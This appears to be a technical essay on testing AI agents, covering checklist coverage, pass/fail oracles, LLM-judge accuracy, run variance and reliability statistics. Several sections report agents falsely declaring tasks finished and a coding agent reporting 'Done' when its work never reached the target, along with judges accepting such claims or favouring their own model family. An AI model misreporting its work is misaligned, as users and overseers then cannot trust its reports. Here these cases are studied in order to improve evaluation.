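An automatic tester can find a bug only if one of its tests creates the situation in which the bug appears. In *WebTestBench*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how many such situations language models overlook. They used an AI tool to build 100 web applications from written descriptions. People then listed 1,750 things to check, of which 448 turned out to be defective. Ten models wrote their own checklists from the same descriptions and tested the applications in a browser.

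The measure of completeness is

coverage = human-written items that match a generated item / all human-written items

Overall coverage ranged from 60% to 66%. The models covered 76–83% of the functions that a description mentions, but only 40–54% of the constraints, which descriptions often omit. For example, a description of a system for booking meeting rooms may leave out the rule that two people can't book the same room at the same time.

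Kong and colleagues also gave some of the models the human-written checklist, to see how well they would test with a complete one.

| Model | Coverage of its own checklist | F1 with its own checklist | F1 with the human checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 63.1% | 26.4% | 46.8% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 63.5% | 25.1% | 31.9% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 66.0% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.7% | 21.9% | 49.2% |

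GPT-5.1 found 33.3% of the defects with its own checklist and 63.4% with the human one, so using its own checklist nearly halved the number it found. It missed the remaining defects because of problems in the testing itself. Models often treated a feature as working if they saw no sign of a fault, or treated a slow page as a broken one.

The coverage figures probably understate the quality of the models' checklists somewhat. The models wrote their checklists without opening the applications, whereas people explored them first and adjusted their lists. The models also got no credit for sensible items missing from the human list. These models are about a year old, so current ones may well write better checklists.

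SpecOps's F1 of 0.89 isn't comparable to the 26.4% on WebTestBench, because WebTestBench counts every known defect, including those that no generated item covers, while SpecOps's score leaves out any bug that its tests didn't trigger. One advantage of SpecOps is that its Judge can report a problem that nobody listed, such as the placeholder, as long as the problem occurs during the test. For example, a Judge with no checklist might report a double booking, but only if some test includes an attempt to book the same room twice.

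Testers can look for the unsaid rules in other documents. AgentPex, the tool in *Willful Disobedience*, extracts rules from an agent's own instructions and checks its runs against them. On 424 runs from τ²-bench, it found violations that checking only the outcome had missed. *AgenTest* (2026) mines business rules and turns each one into a test with a starting condition, an action and an expected result. ASSERT, an open-source tool that Microsoft describes in *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT*, starts from requirements that someone has written in plain language. These methods could help with a rule such as "never refund without confirmation", but they would help less with something like the placeholder, which nobody thinks to forbid.

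### What people still did, and which agents they tested

Each test was fully automated, but Ahmed and colleagues did some of the preparation themselves. After a language model extracted features from the agents' documentation, they made a separate list of features from earlier benchmarks and added some of these. They added only features that were feasible to test, which may have excluded some of the harder ones. The final list covers 20 of the 25 email features and 39 of the 44 file features from the benchmarks. They also saved the necessary logins in the browser, wrote the function that sends email, and expanded the chatbot's staff database to 25 people.

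People also decided which reports were correct. A developer could run SpecOps without doing this, but would want to check the reports, since about one in twelve was false. Checking them takes some judgement, because several of the Judge's criteria depend on what is "unreasonable".

The total of 164 may count the same fault several times, since the annotators matched bugs to individual runs. For example, an agent that never fills in its signature could produce a bug in every test that involves writing an email. *AgenTest* makes a similar point about its own results, where many failed runs can break the same rule under the same conditions. A developer might therefore have far fewer than 164 distinct faults to fix.

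The comparison with AutoGPT is weak evidence for the value of the four phases. AutoGPT couldn't process images, so it worked from written descriptions of screenshots, and it lacked SpecOps's keyboard and mouse tools. An agent that can't see the screen will struggle to operate a browser extension. A better comparison would give a single agent the same tools and have it do all four phases, or remove one specialist at a time from SpecOps. Without such a test, it's hard to separate the effect of the division of labour from that of the tools. Current models are much better at operating computers than AutoGPT was, and one of them might manage the whole test from a single set of instructions.

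The agents under test were simple by the standards of late 2026. The HR chatbot was a small open-source project with about 400 GitHub stars, and TaxyAI had about 1,200. ProxyAI was a commercial product whose original site has closed since Salesforce bought the company, so nobody can repeat those 17 tests. On average, nearly two bugs appeared per test. A good current agent should make fewer mistakes, which would affect precision even if SpecOps worked just as well.

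Suppose a better agent shows a tenth as many bugs, or 19 in 99 tests. With the same recall, SpecOps would report about 16 of them. If it still made 15 false reports, its precision would fall from 92% to about 52%, and nearly half the reports a developer checked would be false. The existing results partly support this worry. SpecOps had a precision of 98% on TaxyAI, which had almost four bugs per test, and 79% on the HR chatbot, which had fewer than one. But its precision was 93% on Open Interpreter, which had the fewest bugs per test, so the pattern isn't consistent. Newer models as the Judge might also make fewer false reports.

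### Later systems

None of the later systems described here repeats all of SpecOps with newer models on real applications. MATester probably comes closest as a tester of existing agents. It limits each run to five minutes and 20 rounds, and takes the majority of three verdicts from its judge, GPT-4o. But it creates its test tasks by having ChatGPT vary the agents' original ones. AgentEval and AgenTest generate more of the test themselves, but they test agents that hold conversations and call tools, not agents that work through a screen.

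Researchers have made more progress on preparing environments automatically, partly because developers need huge numbers of tasks to train agents. In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) generated 32,112 tasks, each with a starting state and a checking script. One agent writes the code that produces the starting state and a finished state, in which the task is already complete. A separate agent writes the checking script without access to that code. Wang and colleagues separate these jobs because an agent that does both tends to check whether its own construction steps took place, not whether the task is complete.

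They then run the check on both states and accept the task only if the results differ. In the email example, the check would have to fail the mailbox that holds only David's message and pass the one that also holds a correct reply. SpecOps has no equivalent step. This step wouldn't suit every test. In τ-bench's impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, the correct final state is the same as the starting state, so any check of the state would give the same result for both.

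CUA-Gym uses 16 desktop applications and 94 web applications. The web applications are mock versions, because a program can't fill real websites with data, inspect them and reset them at will. Gym-Anything uses real software, but only free programs that the tester can host without an online account or special hardware. About 3,400 of the 16,600 programs in its catalogue qualified. Gmail wouldn't qualify, because it needs an online account. SpecOps uses the real Gmail but can do little to prepare it beyond adding messages.

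*NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that does much the same job as the Infrastructure Manager. It works out which files a request depends on, creates them, and has a language model replace vague references in the request with the actual names. The purpose is again to collect training data.

People still build the environments for *OSWORLD 2.0*, including some features that SpecOps lacks. A simulated user can answer the agent's questions when information is missing, and the environment can change while the agent is working. SpecOps could in principle use its one email function to have David send a correction while ProxyAI is still writing the reply. But SpecOps finishes setting up the inbox before the agent starts, so its tests can't show whether the agent would notice such a change.

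## Deciding whether the agent passed

In SpecOps, a language model decides whether ProxyAI answered David's email properly. A tester could instead accept the agent's own report, check the final state of the mailbox with a script, or read a log of events inside the mail program.

| Oracle | What it needs | What it can miss in the email example | Does it work on an application the tester doesn't control? |
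|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | The closing message | An email that the agent says it sent but didn't | Yes |
| A script that checks the final state | Access to the sent folder, and a rule written in advance | A placeholder that nobody wrote a rule against, or an email to the wrong David that the agent later deleted | Only if a test account shows the relevant records |
| A log of events in the application | Code inside the mail program that records each action | A placeholder, or anything else that no rule mentions | Usually not |
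| An LLM judge that reads the trajectory | Screenshots, actions and messages from the run | Anything the recording doesn't show, or that the model overlooks | Yes |

### The agent's own report

The agent's own report takes no extra work to collect, but Advani's customer-service runs showed how often it can be false. Web agents also make false reports. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents on browser tasks after deliberately interfering with the environment. Four of the six text-based agents declared at least 99% of these runs finished, but 54–85% of the runs they declared finished had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared only about 65% finished, and more than half of those had failed. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted an Amazon return, received a forged success message, and stopped without checking the order's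 status. The interference was meant to make agents fail, so they probably make fewer false claims in ordinary use.

An agent can also do real work and then wrongly report that it has met the request. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a different branch, so the changes never reached it. Claims that overstate success, as this one did, make up 69.3% of the unfaithful claims in the paper.

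### Checking the application itself

A script that reads the final state doesn't depend on what the agent says, but when it errs, it usually rejects good work, as has happened with OSWorld. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) manually audited the runs that OSWorld-Verified's scripts had passed and found no wrong passes. But among the Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs that the scripts had failed, two annotators found 37 and 35 successes, and agreed on 34 of them. One script looked for a new column only in position C, when the agent had put it in D. Epoch AI found checks that were too lax, but a lax check causes a wrong pass only when an agent does the job badly in the way the check allows.

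A final-state script also doesn't check how the agent reached that state. Advani cites a study of τ-bench in which 27–78% of the passes involved a procedural violation, such as a skipped policy check. An event log can record such steps. For *WebPageBench*, Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026) built six mock Russian-language websites that log each significant action by a user or agent. Each of the 152 tasks has a list of required events. To buy a rail ticket from Moscow to St Petersburg, for example, the agent has to choose the two cities, the date, the train and the tariff, add the ticket to the basket, and pay. An agent that chooses the wrong tariff fails the task even if it meets the other six conditions.

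The conditions can't specify the order of events, so they couldn't require an agent to ask for confirmation before it pays. They also only require events to happen, so an agent that bought the right ticket and an unwanted one would apparently pass unless a condition on quantity caught it.

Emelyanov and colleagues recorded separately whether each agent declared the task finished. They tested 24 combinations of model and harness, and the table shows six of them.

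| Model and harness | Declared finished | Confirmed by the log | Declared but not confirmed | Confirmed but not declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenManus | 100% | 59.2% | 40.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenHands | 63.8% | 62.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenManus | 100% | 82.2% | 17.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenHands | 46.1% | 57.2% | 0.7% | 11.8% |
| OpenCUA-72B, screenshots only | 72.4% | 42.1% | 30.3% | 0% |
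| Fara-1.5-9B, screenshots only | 57.2% | 63.8% | 7.9% | 14.5% |

Agents declared more successes than the log showed in 18 of the 24 combinations and fewer in five, four of which used OpenHands. The harness made a large difference for GPT-5.6 Luna, whose gap was 41 points in OpenManus and about one point in OpenHands. Each combination ran only once, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

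In some harnesses, a "done" signal may mean only that the agent has stopped. Advani excluded two types of agent from part of his study because they wrote "success" at the end of every run they completed. The 41-point gap is therefore strong evidence against using the signal to decide whether an agent passed, but weaker evidence that GPT-5.6 Luna would tell a user something false.

WebPageBench can log events because its developers wrote the websites. A tester can't add such code to Gmail or DoorDash.

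### How ClawBench judges a run on someone else's website

A final-state script wouldn't work for ClawBench either. Its developers can't read DoorDash's database, and because they block the final request for safety, there is no order to look up afterwards. Instead, they record five layers of evidence from each run:

- a video of the browser
- a screenshot after each action
- the web traffic, including the contents of requests
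- the agent's messages, with its reasoning and tool calls
- the clicks, keystrokes and scrolling that the browser registered.

The last layer shows what the agent did, regardless of what it wrote about its actions.

A person first completes each task with the same recording switched on, which produces a reference run. An annotator then finds the request in the traffic that would place the order or submit the form, and notes its address, method and required fields. When an agent's browser sends a matching request, the system saves the contents and blocks the request. The judge, a Claude Code agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares the agent's run with the human one under a fixed set of rules and returns a pass or a fail with an explanation.

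Zhang and colleagues give two examples of why the judge needs more than one kind of evidence. On DoorDash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that both items in its basket were correct, and it reached the checkout page. But it never completed the checkout, and its final request lacked the required cart number. In the skincare order that stopped halfway through the street address, the shop's checkout page had already sent a request of the expected type, with the address, city and phone number empty. A check for the request type alone would have passed the run.

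Another tester might also set some of the rules differently. An agent that has to stop at phone verification can pass if it did everything correctly up to that point, but an agent that can't get past a CAPTCHA fails. In one run, the judge reported that the agent had entered a phone number that wasn't in the user's data, but still passed the agent.

The eight models' success rates work out to 215 passes in 1,224 runs, but the system intercepted a final request in only 111 of those runs. At least 104 passes, nearly half, must therefore rest on other evidence, which makes the judge's accuracy especially important.

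### What the audit of ClawBench's judge shows

Zhang and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human verdicts on all 153 tasks. The two agreed on 93.46% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs and 84.97% of GPT-5.4's, though the GPT-5.4 figure obscures a serious problem.

For GPT-5.4, the judge passed 10 runs and the human passed 13. Agreement on 84.97% of 153 runs means 130 agreements and 23 disagreements. If *x* is the number of runs that both passed, then

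disagreements = (10 − *x*) + (13 − *x*) = 23 − 2*x*

There were 23 disagreements, so *x* = 0. The judge and the human did not agree on a single pass.

| | Human passed | Human failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passed | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Judge failed | 13 | 130 | 143 |
| Total | 13 | 140 | 153 |

Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

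Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement. *pₑ* is the agreement we would expect if the judge and the human kept their own pass rates but gave their verdicts independently. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance, and negative for anything worse than chance. For GPT-5.4,

*pₑ* = (10/153 × 13/153) + (143/153 × 140/153) ≈ 0.861

κ ≈ (0.850 − 0.861) / (1 − 0.861) ≈ −0.08

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge passed 51 runs and disagreed with the human on 10. If the human also passed 51, chance agreement (*pₑ*) is about 0.556 and Cohen's κ is about 0.85. κ is nearly the same for any other number of human passes consistent with 10 disagreements.

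These kappas are calculated from the published table, and Zhang and colleagues do not report them. The appendix section "Safety and Evaluator Audits" covers only the interception of requests and has no breakdown of the judge's verdicts to check the calculation against. One of the numbers in the table could be wrong.

If the numbers are right, a judge that failed all 153 of GPT-5.4's runs without looking at them would have agreed with the human on 140 (91.5%), more than the real judge did. When nearly every run fails, raw agreement is a poor measure of a judge, because most of it comes from obvious failures. The real judge's pass rate was still close to the human's (6.5% compared with 8.5%), so GPT-5.4's score looks reasonable. But the human had failed all ten runs that the judge passed, so they would mislead a developer who opened them to learn what GPT-5.4 does well.

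Kappa, however, depends on how common passes are, and when they are rare, a few errors can lower it sharply. It helps to report the underlying counts too. For example, the human confirmed none of the judge's 10 passes for GPT-5.4 and at least 41 of its 51 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The audit may also overstate how often the judge agrees with humans. Zhang and colleagues tuned the judge's instructions on a set of runs with human verdicts, editing the rules case by case until the judge's verdict matched the human's. If the audit included any of those runs, agreement would be higher than on new runs.

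### How accurate other LLM judges are

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) tested 12 LLM judges on 1,302 web-agent runs labeled by experts. No judge's precision reached 70%, so more than 30% of the runs each one passed were really failures. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, found 83.1% of the real successes. The benchmarks' own scripts had a higher precision, 83.8%, but found only 55.9% of the real successes.

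These errors can change which agent looks better. On WebArena, the experts' judgments gave the GPT-4o agent a success rate of 42.3% and the Qwen2.5-VL agent 33.3%. Both the scripts (25.6% and 29.5%) and the GPT-4o judge (50.0% and 52.6%) ranked the Qwen2.5-VL agent higher.

Many failed runs were marked as passes because the judge accepted the agent's account of what it had done. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened one in the first row but wrote that it had chosen correctly, and the judge repeated the claim. Another agent had to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the basket, and the judge described this as a purchase.

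Advani measured the same weakness in customer service. He tested how often a judge would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect judge would score 1. None of the five models scored above 0.65 with any of the sets of instructions tried, even when the judge could read the full task specification. Confident closing language made the judges more likely to consider a task complete, whether or not it was. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen.

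Advani repeated the test on AppWorld, where the best judge scored 0.54. This result is weak evidence because the AppWorld test compares false successes with failures that the agent admitted. A perfect judge would mark both as incomplete, so it couldn't separate them either.

More recent judges do better, partly because of how they handle screenshots. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe the Universal Verifier, which first writes a list of criteria from the task alone. It then scores every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. If these conflict with what the agent wrote, the screenshots take precedence. A separate step looks for unrequested actions, such as buying a warranty along with a product. The verifier gives one verdict on how well the agent worked and another on whether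 the user got what they wanted. An agent that did everything right but was stopped by a login wall does well on the first and fails the second.

The table compares the second kind of verdict with human labels on 106 runs from Online-Mind2Web. WebJudge is the judge that Xue and colleagues built for that benchmark.

| Judge | κ | Failures wrongly passed | Successes wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
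| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

The two older judges improved with a newer model but remained well behind the Universal Verifier using the same model. Pairs of human annotators agreed at a κ of 0.53–0.57, so 0.58 may be close to the limit for these labels. Human labels also depend on the guidelines. When Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's experts had called successes, they judged eight to be failures.

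The Universal Verifier's errors affect weak and strong agents differently. If *a* is the share of failures it wrongly passes, *b* is the share of successes it wrongly fails, and *p* is the agent's true success rate, then

measured rate = (1 − *b*)*p* + *a*(1 − *p*)

Suppose a judge wrongly passes 8% of failed runs (*a* = 0.08) and wrongly fails 31% of successful ones (*b* = 0.31). An agent that succeeds 20% of the time gets a measured rate of about 20%, because the two kinds of error cancel out, but one that succeeds 80% of the time gets about 57%. A judge that seems well calibrated on today's agents could therefore understate the progress of better ones.

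Two papers from autumn 2026 report much higher agreement. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), annotators who couldn't see the judge's scores rated 475 of 480 accepted runs and 25 of 480 rejected runs as full successes. Adjusted for how often the judge accepts runs, κ was 0.94. *Hippo* (2026) reports a κ of 0.89 on 194 runs, but it first dropped six runs on which its two annotators disagreed or couldn't decide, which are probably the hardest to judge. Its sample was also half passes and half fails by the judge's verdict, which avoids the problem with GPT-5.4's runs but makes the figure hard to compare with ClawBench's. Agreement was perfect on a shopping site and a forum, but κ was only 0.69 on a map site, so a judge with high average agreement may still be unreliable on a new application.

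### Whether judges favour their own model family

ClawBench's judge and its highest-scoring agent both use Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the judge might favour that agent. *GAUGE* (2026) compared two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on the same conversations. On a seven-point scale, Opus gave higher scores than GPT-5.5, and the difference was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for other agents. The two judges still ranked the agents in nearly the same order. The comparison can't show whether Opus is too generous to Claude agents or GPT-5.5 is too harsh on them.

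Judges' bias toward their own model family extends beyond one pair of judges. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four judges scored agents that handled complaints, and each gave its largest advantage to its own family, though GPT-5 did so the least. Not every model has this bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while two weaker Claude models hardly did and Llama 3 8B marked its own down.

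A family's agents may also score higher because they perform better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work showing that simple comparisons can mix bias with real differences in quality. To separate the two, a tester needs verdicts on the same runs from a human or a reliable script. ClawBench's audit has human verdicts, but the judge passed only three fewer of GPT-5.4's runs than the human did, which is too small a difference to show bias. The agent studies above used graded scores for conversations, so they don't show how often family bias would turn a fail into a pass on a recorded web task.

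### What people still have to do

The reference runs are fairly quick. ClawBench's human runs took a median of under four and a half minutes, although an annotator then had to examine the web traffic to identify the final request. Writing good rubrics takes longer. Rosset and colleagues found that language models often add requirements that weren't in the task, and that better rubrics produced about half of the Universal Verifier's improvement. One expert developed the verifier over three weeks and 32 experiments. An automated research agent reached about 70% of the expert's quality in a day, and it improved on the expert's version when it started from that version. But the agent measured its progress against human labels, so it still needed people to judge which runs had succeeded.

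In CAP, Xu and colleagues automate more of this work. A language model writes a checking script for each task from a list of the actions and visual details the task involves, and a judge agent then verifies each item separately. People still had to review the proposed tasks, and they rejected 88 of the 600 in the first round.

Someone also has to audit the judge, preferably without seeing its verdicts. When Rosset and colleagues showed annotators the Universal Verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their own verdicts, nearly all from success to failure. They may have noticed real faults that they had missed, or the verifier's reasoning may have biased them. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labeled 100 runs with exactly the information the judge had, but without seeing its verdicts. This is a fair test of the judge's reasoning, but an auditor has to check the account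 itself to find faults that the recording doesn't show.

An audit of 100 runs leaves considerable uncertainty about how often a judge agrees with people. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a judge agreed on 87 of 100 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 79.0–92.2%. When passes are rare, a random sample of 100 will contain only a few, so it makes sense to sample the judge's passes and fails separately. For GPT-5.4 on ClawBench, an auditor could have checked all ten passes and found that every one was wrong.

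With estimates of *a* and *b* from an audit, a tester can also correct the score:

true rate ≈ (measured rate − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

This turns the measured 57% back into 80%, but only if the judge has the same error rates on the new agent as on the audited ones. ClawBench's judge had a κ of about 0.85 on one model and −0.08 on another, so a tester who adds a new agent should audit some of its runs too.

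## Repeating tests on applications that change

Even with a perfect judge, ProxyAI could pass the email test on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. The model might have written a different reply, Gmail might have moved a button, or the tester's browser might have lost its connection. A developer who installed a new version of the agent on Monday night needs to know which of these caused the failure.

### Three reasons for a different result

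A model's own variation between runs can change an agent's score on a whole benchmark. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* using coding agents, which work on files and don't depend on a changing website. They ran agents based on three open-weight models on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times in each of 12 configurations. Within a configuration, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent's score ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% even at a temperature of zero, the setting at which a model should always pick the most likely next word. This was partly because of rounding and the way servers group requests. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and the agents then followed different strategies.

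Applications change even when the agent stays the same. Zhang and colleagues warn that websites alter their layouts, show different versions to different visitors (A/B tests), vary by region and account, and add defences against bots. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) also lists the time of day and brief changes on the server as sources of variation. Results can vary for these reasons even without a language model. *Software Testing at the Network Layer* (2026) cites a study that visited 1.7 million web pages with five browser setups and got different results even from identical setups.

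Slower changes can make a task impossible. *WebForge* cites an earlier study in which 12% of a sample of web tasks expired within a year. If testers counted expired tasks as failures, an agent that completed 90% of the tasks would score about 79% a year later (0.90 × 0.88) without getting any worse.

The test setup can also fail, for example when a login expires, the browser crashes, or the service that runs the model returns an error. These failures don't reflect the agent's ability, but they can look like the agent's mistakes.

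### Telling the causes apart

On a live service, a single success rate combines all three causes. Let *m* be the probability that the model does the task correctly when everything else works, *a* the probability that the application lets it finish, and *e* the probability that the equipment works. If these are independent, the observed success rate is

*p* = *m* × *a* × *e*

With *m* = 0.90, *a* = 0.95 and *e* = 0.95, *p* is about 0.81. If *m* falls to 0.80, *p* falls to about 0.72. *p* also falls to about 0.72 if *m* stays at 0.90 and *a* falls to 0.84, so it's impossible to tell from the success rate alone whether the agent or the website got worse.

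A tester can estimate *a* × *e* with a fixed script that does the same task without a model. In the email example, a Playwright script could open Gmail, find David's message and send a prepared reply. If the script works 90% of the time and the agent succeeds 81% of the time, *m* is about 0.90. This estimate is rough because a small layout change can break the script while the agent still finds the new button, and a website's bot defences may treat the script and the agent differently.

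To separate *e* from *a*, the tester can check the equipment before and after each run: whether the login still works, whether the request reached the agent, and whether the model's service returned any errors. SpecOps does part of this when it abandons a test after a failed setup. The tester should report such runs separately instead of dropping them, because the agent may have caused the problem. An agent that opens 200 browser tabs and crashes the browser has failed, even though the log shows an equipment fault.

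The most useful control is the old version of the agent. If the tester alternates runs of the old and new versions, any change in Gmail should affect both about equally. If only the new version gets worse, it is the likely cause. If both get worse, the tester should suspect the application, the equipment, or a change the provider made to a model both versions use. Each run needs its own prepared account, or the second agent will find the reply the first one sent.

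Recordings, such as ClawBench's, let someone check a result after the website has changed. A recording can show that a bot check stopped the agent in one run, but not how often that would happen in another hundred runs.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the old version of an agent succeeds 90% of the time and the new one 80%. With ten runs of each, the new version would do at least as well as the old one about 38% of the time, so a tester could easily miss the drop.

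The standard formula for the number of runs of each version is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. *z*₁ is 1.96 if the tester accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. *z*₂ is 0.84 if the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall (80% power). For a fall from 90% to 80%,

*n* ≈ 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 196

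Detecting a fall in success rate from 90% to 70% would take about 59 runs per version, while detecting a fall to 85% would take about 683.

196 runs cost about $143 at the $0.73 per test that Ahmed and colleagues report, and take about 25 hours in sequence at about 7.6 minutes each. They cost about $1,470 at the $7.51 per task that Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost on ClawBench. A full budget would include both amounts, because the $0.73 leaves out the agent under test and the $7.51 is the cost of running its model.

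All these figures are for one version of the agent. If the application never changes, the tester can keep the old version's results and run only the new version. A live service may have changed since the old version was tested, so the tester has to run both versions and pay for both. Zhang and colleagues say that the cost of live runs limited how many repeated trials they could report.

The formula also assumes that runs are independent, which is often false on a live service. If Gmail has problems for an hour, every run in that hour is more likely to fail. Suppose the tester does the runs in batches of ten, and the results within a batch have a correlation of 0.1. The number of runs needed then grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 370 per version. Alternating the two versions within each batch removes much of this effect, because problems with the service then affect both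 versions.

Testing both versions on the same tasks reduces the number of attempts needed, because tasks that an agent always or never solves add no random variation when repeated. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a gain of two percentage points takes about nine runs of the full benchmark, and detecting a gain of one point takes about 36. For a benchmark of 500 tasks, nine runs are 4,500 attempts, compared with about 9,000 under the formula for independent runs at the same success rate. However, many developers run a benchmark only once and report gains of two or three points, which could be due to chance.

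### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent that eventually gets the email right may be good enough for someone who checks each draft and can ask for another. It isn't good enough for someone who lets the agent send mail unsupervised. If each run succeeds with probability *p* and the runs are independent, then

- the probability of at least one success in *k* runs, called pass@*k*, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*
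- the probability of success in all *k* runs, called pass^*k*, is *p*^*k*.

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs (pass@5) and a 59% chance of succeeding in all five (pass^5). At an 80% success rate, pass@5 is still 99.97%, but pass^5 is only 33%. A tester who retries until a run succeeds would therefore hardly notice the drop from 90% to 80%, but a user who needs five correct emails in a row would.

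In practice, the tester doesn't know *p* and has to estimate both measures from *N* runs with *c* successes. If C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, the unbiased estimates are

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*N* − *c*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

If ProxyAI passes eight of ten runs, the estimate of pass^3 is 56/120, or about 47%. Cubing the observed pass rate of 0.8 gives 51%, but this method slightly overestimates pass^3 on average.

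Evaluators should calculate these figures for each task and then average them, because tasks differ in difficulty. One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues had an average success rate of 34.4%. If every task had been equally hard, its pass@5 would have been about 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, because the agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

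### ThinkingBox: twenty runs of every task

Researchers at Microsoft and four universities built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents can repeatedly succeed at office work. The programmed sandbox has 507 tasks from five fictional businesses, including a hotel company and a car insurer. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a traveller who asks for a quiet room. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty. To pass, the agent must add the request to the booking and mark the support ticket as solved, but it can work in any order.

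Each run starts new copies of the simulated tools, loads the same records and deletes everything afterwards, so twenty runs of a task can happen at once without affecting each other. When a run ends, a program compares the whole database with the expected one. In 30 tasks, a language model also checks a specific point in the agent's final message, such as whether it explains that a quiet room isn't guaranteed.

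Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models on every task 20 times. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks passed at least once in 20 runs | Tasks passed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 16.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
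| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 7.5% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 scored equally well on a single run, but the number of tasks passed in every run was nearly twice as high for Claude Opus 5. Kimi-K3 passed more tasks at least once than any other model, but it passed few of them consistently. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra never passed 147 of the 507 tasks, but it passed 231 of the other 360 in every run.

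The last column shows the share of the 507 tasks that each model passed in all 20 runs. The paper's figures are higher for most models (such as 30.6% for GPT-5.4) because it uses the formula (*c*/20)²⁰, where *c* is the number of successful runs, which gives a task with 19 successes 36% credit. But its figure for Claude Opus 5, 47.5%, counts only tasks passed in all 20 runs, so the published column seems to mix two measures and makes Claude Opus 5's lead look smaller than it is.

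Some of the variation comes from sources other than the agent's model. Li, Ko and colleagues count service errors as failures, but these seem to be rare. In a sample of 9,157 conversations, only 63 ended in a technical error. The simulated user, played by GPT-5.4-mini, also words its answers differently each time and sometimes makes things up. Two LLM judges flagged 10.4% of its replies to GPT-5.4 as containing unsupported or contradictory claims, compared with 1.7% of its replies to Claude Opus 5. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of flagged replies across all models, so the true rates are probably lower. Still, some of GPT-5.4's inconsistency may come from the simulated user.

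Checking the database was essential. In an analysis of 79,853 failed runs by 12 models, 67% had ended normally, changed some data and received no error from the last tool. A test that checked only for these signs would have passed them. In 43% of the failed runs, the agent had made a change it shouldn't have. If the tester couldn't reset the account, such changes would still be there when the next run began.

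This much repetition is practical because ThinkingBox runs in a sandbox. Testing each model took 10,140 runs, which would cost about $76,000 at ClawBench's cost per run for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Keeping the application still

One way to keep a website from changing between tests is to save its pages. Mind2Web, an early benchmark with 2,350 tasks, gives the agent saved pages and tests whether it can predict a person's next action at each step. However, the agent can't reach any page that the person didn't visit.

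For *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built a working encyclopedia, news site and shop, each in six versions that represent different eras of the web. They used pages from the Internet Archive as a guide. The tasks and data are the same in every version, so a large difference in scores must come from the design. They tested small open models, running each one three times on every task.

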